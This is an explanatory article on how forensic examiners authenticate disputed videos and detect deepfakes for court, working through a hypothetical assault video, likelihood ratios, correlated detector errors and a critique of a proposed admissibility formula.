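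An examiner could make admission more likely by testing one fixed version of a detector on known real and fake pictures that show scenes similar to the exhibit's and have been put through the same platforms. If the detector flagged 60% of the fakes and 2% of the genuine pictures, a flag would have a measured likelihood ratio of 30. That would be a respectable basis for a limited opinion under Rule 702, but the examiner would still have to show under *Frye* that the relevant experts accept the approach.

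A score that fails this test might still influence the case, because a judge applying the second step of draft Rule 901(c) could consider it even though the jury would never hear it. If an unvalidated score could satisfy the first step, the opponent's initial showing of fabrication, anyone with access to a free website could challenge a genuine recording.

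## How does an examiner reach a conclusion about a disputed file?

An examiner usually has several findings of different strength and must turn them into one opinion that a court can use. In a hypothetical case, a bystander films a man punching another man outside a takeaway at 23:14 on a Saturday. She gives her phone to the police nine days later, and the prosecution relies on the 40-second video. The defendant says he was not there and the video is fake.

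The examiner first has to define "fake". The Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), a US body that writes guidance for forensic laboratories, recommends setting out competing propositions before the examination starts. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* (2025) gives "the image is authentic" and "the image is not authentic" as examples. These are too broad for the assault video, because a finding can be strong evidence against one kind of fake and almost none against another. The examiner could instead test the claim that the phone recorded the scene against two alternatives: that somebody generated the whole video and copied it onto the phone, and that somebody replaced the attacker's face in a real recording.

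SWGDE also advises laboratories to keep irrelevant information from the examiner. Knowing that the defendant has a previous conviction for assault would not help the examiner analyse a file, but it could bias a close judgement.

### Securing the phone and the native file

The police disconnect the phone from all networks, because a cloud service or a remote command could change or erase its contents. The examiner confirms that there is legal authority to search the phone and then copies its storage. The copy should include the native file, not just the version the bystander texted to a friend. In *Detecting Deep Fakes*, Ball (2026) advises lawyers to demand native files and, where necessary, an examination of the device, because fabricated media often lack the coherent metadata of genuine recordings.

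Finding the video in the phone's camera folder does not show that the phone recorded it. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication* warns that someone can edit a video elsewhere and put it back on the device before handing it over. The examiner therefore checks the file against other data on the phone. The photo library may list the video as an import, or its file number may not fit between those of the recordings made before and after it. Making all of these details agree is much harder than changing one date.

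The examiner hashes the copy immediately, stores it untouched and works on duplicates. A custody log lists everyone who has held the phone or a copy, with the times and what they did. If a test requires separating the sound from the pictures, the examiner can hash the decoded sound before and after to show that the conversion did not change it. But the hash can reveal only changes made after the video was copied, so it does not cover the nine days when the bystander had the phone.

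### Test recordings and the sensor pattern

Next, the examiner makes test recordings on the same phone or on another of the same model and software version. Using the same phone requires permission because recording changes its data. The recordings should cover every camera mode. The examiner also sends some of them through the messaging and cloud services that the bystander used, so that the reference files include ones processed in the ways the disputed file might have been.

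If the video's container matches recordings saved directly by the camera app, that is evidence against careless fabrication, but weaker evidence against forgery by someone who copied the structure of a real file. SWGDE says examiners should not rely on metadata alone and recommends reading it with more than one tool, since the tools can be wrong.

The street was dark, and low light weakens the sensor pattern. SWGDE's video guide calls illumination and resolution critical, and warns that the pattern may reflect the compression or the phone model rather than the individual device. SWGDE's image guide is less careful. In its worked example, police seize two phones, and an analyst compares the disputed images with test pictures from both and concludes that one of the phones took the disputed images. The example does not mention testing other phones of the same model, which could also have matched.

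The examiner in the assault case therefore also compares the phone's pattern with 300 clips from other phones of that model. If none match, the false-match rate is probably below 1%. Suppose the phone's own clips match only 40% of the time in similar light. A match is then at least 40 times as probable if this phone recorded the video as if another phone of that model did. A failure to match would be weak evidence against the phone, because its own clips fail to match 60% of the time.

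Ferrara, Haraksim and Beslay (2021), in *Performance Evaluation of Source Camera Attribution by Using Likelihood Ratio Methods*, note that evaluations of camera matching typically stop at similarity scores that are hard to interpret. Converting the score to a likelihood ratio avoids this problem, but the result still applies only to the pixels tested. After a face swap, the rest of the frame would still contain the original camera's sensor pattern, and a small, dark face may have too few usable pixels to test separately.

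### Provenance record and watermark

If the phone does not sign its videos and a public detector finds no watermark, the examiner reports both results but gives them almost no weight.

A missing watermark is evidence against an AI service as the source of a file only if the service was already marking its output when the file was made, and marking can start before it is announced. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (July 2026) ran OpenAI's checker on 200 images from the company's GPT-Image-2 model that people had posted on X in April. The first SynthID watermarks appeared in images posted on 25 April, more than three weeks before OpenAI announced them. Of the 55 images posted from that day on, 36 had the mark. The absence of a mark in a picture posted that week is therefore only about three times as probable if the picture came from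 elsewhere as if it came from GPT-Image-2 (100% against 35%).

### Cloud logs, other cameras and witnesses

The bystander controls her phone but not her cloud provider's servers. If the provider's log shows that the phone backed up a file with the same hash at 23:16, the nine days no longer matter, because a forger would have had to finish the video within two minutes of the assault or prepare it in advance. Ball recommends pursuing such third-party records. Investigators should request them before the companies delete their logs.

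The takeaway's security camera may show the same fight from another angle. SWGDE's *Guidelines for Video Evidence Canvassing and Collection* (2021) cover the search for such footage, which is urgent because many recorders overwrite old material. The examiner can compare the two videos for details that a forger is unlikely to have known, such as the number of seconds between the punch and a passing bus. If the security recorder uses a proprietary format, it is almost impossible to edit the footage and save it in that format again, according to SWGDE's video guide.

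If a security camera shows the same movements as the bystander's video, the video is very unlikely to be a complete fabrication. The attacker's face could still have been swapped, unless the security camera also shows his face or something else that identifies him. Investigators should ask witnesses what they saw before showing them the video, because people who have watched it may describe the video instead of what they remember.

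None of these file tests can show whether the fight was staged. SWGDE's video guide notes that a video can be a camera original of a scripted scene. Hospital records of the victim's injuries would be better evidence on that point.

### The same case with only a reposted copy

Now suppose that nobody knows who filmed the assault, and the police have only a copy from an anonymous social media account.

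| Step | With the phone | With only the repost |
|---|---|---|
| Native file | Available | Missing, unless police trace the person who filmed it |
| Hash and custody log | Start when police copy the phone | Start at the download |
| File structure | Can point to the camera app or an editing program | Shows mainly the platform's own processing |
| Sensor pattern | Usable in the brighter frames | No phone to compare, and recompression has weakened the pattern |
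| Provenance record | Readable, if the phone made one | Probably gone |
| Watermark | Readable, if there is one | May survive |
| Platform and cloud records | Confirm when the file existed | May identify the uploader |
| Other cameras and witnesses | Available | Available, once investigators know the place and time |

The request to the platform becomes the most important step, because it may lead back to the phone. The platform may also have kept the file as the user uploaded it, which would be a better copy than the public one.

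The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, written by the UN human rights office and the University of California, Berkeley, is a guide to collecting online material. For evidence in court, it sets a minimum of the web address, the page's source code and a dated capture of the whole page. It also recommends saving the media file, comments, the uploader's details, the collector's name and a hash. Investigators should describe the post as the "first copy found online", since an earlier version may have disappeared or been sent in private messages.

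The protocol divides verification into checks on the source, the file and the content. The account's earlier posts may show whether its owner lives in the city. The platform will have replaced the file's original metadata, so the content may be the most useful of the three. Investigators can match buildings to a map and check the apparent time against the weather or, in daylight, the length of shadows.

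These checks can connect the video to the right street on the right night, but they cannot detect a face swap, which would keep the real street. If the examiner has only the repost and no other footage, they may have to report that the examination was inconclusive about the attacker's identity.

### Writing the report

SWGDE's video guide lists three possible results: consistent with an original, inconsistent with an original, and inconclusive. Examiners should explain any finding that goes against their opinion and avoid language that implies certainty, except about known alterations. A comparably trained person must review the work independently. The image guide adds that examiners should not give numerical probabilities without a proper scientific foundation.

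A finding that the assault video is "consistent with an original" is incomplete, because the video may be equally consistent with a careful forgery. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* criticises conclusions of this kind, including those drawn from uncalibrated verbal scales, such as "probable identification".

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI, 2024) instead bases evaluative reports on a likelihood ratio for competing propositions. The examiner assesses the findings and does not give an opinion on which proposition is true. NIST's *Communicating Forensic Findings*, a presentation on the European guideline, places this distinction at the core of the report. For the sensor test, the examiner could write: "This match is at least 40 times more probable if the bystander's phone recorded the video than if another phone of the same model did."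 This does not mean that the video is 40 times more likely to be genuine than fake.

Many laboratories express the ratio in words. One common scale calls a ratio of 2 to 10 weak support, 10 to 100 moderate support, 100 to 1,000 moderately strong support and 1,000 to 10,000 strong support, with further grades above that. The sensor match would count as moderate support. The words are useful only if the report also gives the scale, since a juror may well take "moderate" to mean less than 40 to 1.

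The guidelines disagree about how to assess findings that nobody can measure. *Current state*, a review of how scientists assess DNA evidence, reports that the ENFSI guideline requires a number for every assessment. The UK's Forensic Science Regulator permits assessments in words where appropriate. ENFSI lets examiners draw on expert knowledge as well as data, so an examiner could use judgement to assign the cloud log a number, but that would be hard to reconcile with SWGDE's warning about numbers. The UK approach suits the log better because the examiner can explain what a forger would have had to do by 23:16 and let the court judge how likely that is.

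An international standard, ISO (2025), sets requirements for interpretation, whether an opinion comes from human judgement or a statistical model. A companion standard, ISO (2025), covers reporting, including the review of case records. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) recommends likelihood ratios and methods that are calibrated and validated under casework conditions, but most deepfake detectors do not meet these recommendations.

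*Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* shows how to convert a detector's score into a likelihood ratio. Like ENFSI, it has the examiner supply the ratio and the court decide how much evidence is enough, given the other evidence and the consequences of a mistake.

### When two findings share a cause

Suppose the defence runs two detectors on the assault video and both flag it. Each flag has a likelihood ratio of 18. If 1% of comparable videos are fake, multiplying the ratios seems to settle the matter:

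**18 × 18 = 324, and odds of 1 to 99 become 324 to 99, a probability of about 77%**

This is correct only if the detectors err independently. If both respond to the same cue, such as blocky compression in dark scenes, the second will flag whatever the first flags and adds nothing. The ratio then stays at 18, and the probability that the video is fake is about 15%. The general rule is:

**ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B among files that A has already flagged**

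Suppose the second detector flags 90% of the fakes that the first has flagged, but also half of the genuine videos that the first has wrongly flagged. Its flag multiplies the ratio by only 90 ÷ 50 = 1.8, which brings the combined ratio to 32 and the probability to about 25%. To find the 50% figure, a laboratory has to run both detectors on the same genuine files and count how many of the first detector's false flags the second repeats.

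*Abductive Corroboration* ran three detectors on 2,000 real photographs and 2,000 AI images. At least two detectors wrongly flagged the same real photograph in 33 cases, compared with about 19 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly all the overlap came from two of the detectors. Multiplying their separate likelihood ratios, about 5 and 14, gives about 73, but the ratio when both flagged an image was only about 42. Even 42 may be too high for other files, because the real photographs were Flickr pictures from 2014 or earlier and the AI images came from X in 2026, and the detectors could have been responding partly to that difference.

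Programs can also be wrong when they agree that a picture is real. Yu and colleagues found that 222 of their 600 AI images (37%) were each accepted as real by at least 18 of the 24 programs. Even if at least 18 programs also accepted every genuine photograph, that level of agreement would be only 2.7 times as probable for a genuine photograph as for an AI image.

Software that combines detectors can give a confident result even when most of its scores are missing. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merges five scores from three detectors. Three of the scores come from versions of one detector that prepare images in the same way, so a single fault can remove all three. In one test, four scores were missing and the remaining one indicated a real image, yet the system gave a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. An examiner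 should therefore record which detectors returned a result and count several versions of one program as a single source.

The same rule applies to the findings that support the video. Its container, camera settings and dates may all match because the phone recorded it, or because a forger copied them together from a real file, so the examiner should assess them as one finding. The cloud log comes from a company with no connection to the sensor test, so it is much more reasonable to treat those two as separate findings and combine them.

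Findings can also stop being useful when the defence changes its theory. Suppose it now argues that the bystander filmed a screen showing an AI video. The container, the sensor pattern and a camera's signature would look the same whether the bystander filmed a screen or the real event, so each now has a ratio close to 1. Multiplying their old ratios would give a large number, but it would address a claim the defence has abandoned. Signs of a screen in the picture would help test the new claim, as would the takeaway's footage.

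### A formula that cannot reach its own threshold

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, in their July 2026 preprint, propose a formula that turns technical scores into legal thresholds. It gives a file three scores between 0 and 1: one for its signed record, one for its watermark and one for an "attestation", a cryptographic proof that a particular AI model produced the file. With the paper's weights for domestic courts, the formula is:

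**combined score = 1 − (1 − 0.60 × record) × (1 − 0.30 × watermark) × (1 − 0.10 × attestation)**

The paper then calculates what it calls a likelihood ratio:

**ratio = combined score ÷ (1 − combined score)**

The paper requires a ratio of at least 10 for a court to admit the item. Even if all three scores are perfect, the combined score is 1 − 0.40 × 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.748 and the ratio is 0.748 ÷ 0.252, or about 3, so no file can pass. Yet the paper's results table lists admissibility as supported even for files that another AI model has regenerated.

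Different weights would not fix the method. The three weights must add up to 1, and the researchers tried them in steps of 0.05. A ratio of 10 is possible only if one component has a weight of at least 0.90, which contradicts the paper's main recommendation that courts should not rely on any single scheme.

The ratio is the odds form of a score, not a likelihood ratio, because the formula leaves out how probable the finding would be under a rival hypothesis. Likelihood ratios can be calculated from the paper's own measurements. Its combined system detected 92.1% of marked files after ordinary laundering and 41.3% after deliberate removal attacks, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Those rates imply likelihood ratios of about 920 and 410 for marked against unmarked files. Both are far above 10, although the paper calls admissibility "contestable" after removal attacks.

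The formula also treats all three scores as support for "authentic provenance". In the assault case, a watermark from an AI generator would be evidence for the defence, but it would raise the video's combined score. A genuine phone video would normally have neither an AI watermark nor an attestation, so even with a perfect camera signature, its combined score would be 0.60 and its ratio 1.5.

Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva assume that the three components are independent because they work in different ways, but one act can damage several of them. In the paper's tests, ordinary laundering removed every signed record and reduced detection of all three watermarks.

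The threshold of 10 is the paper's own proposal, since Rule 901 sets no number.
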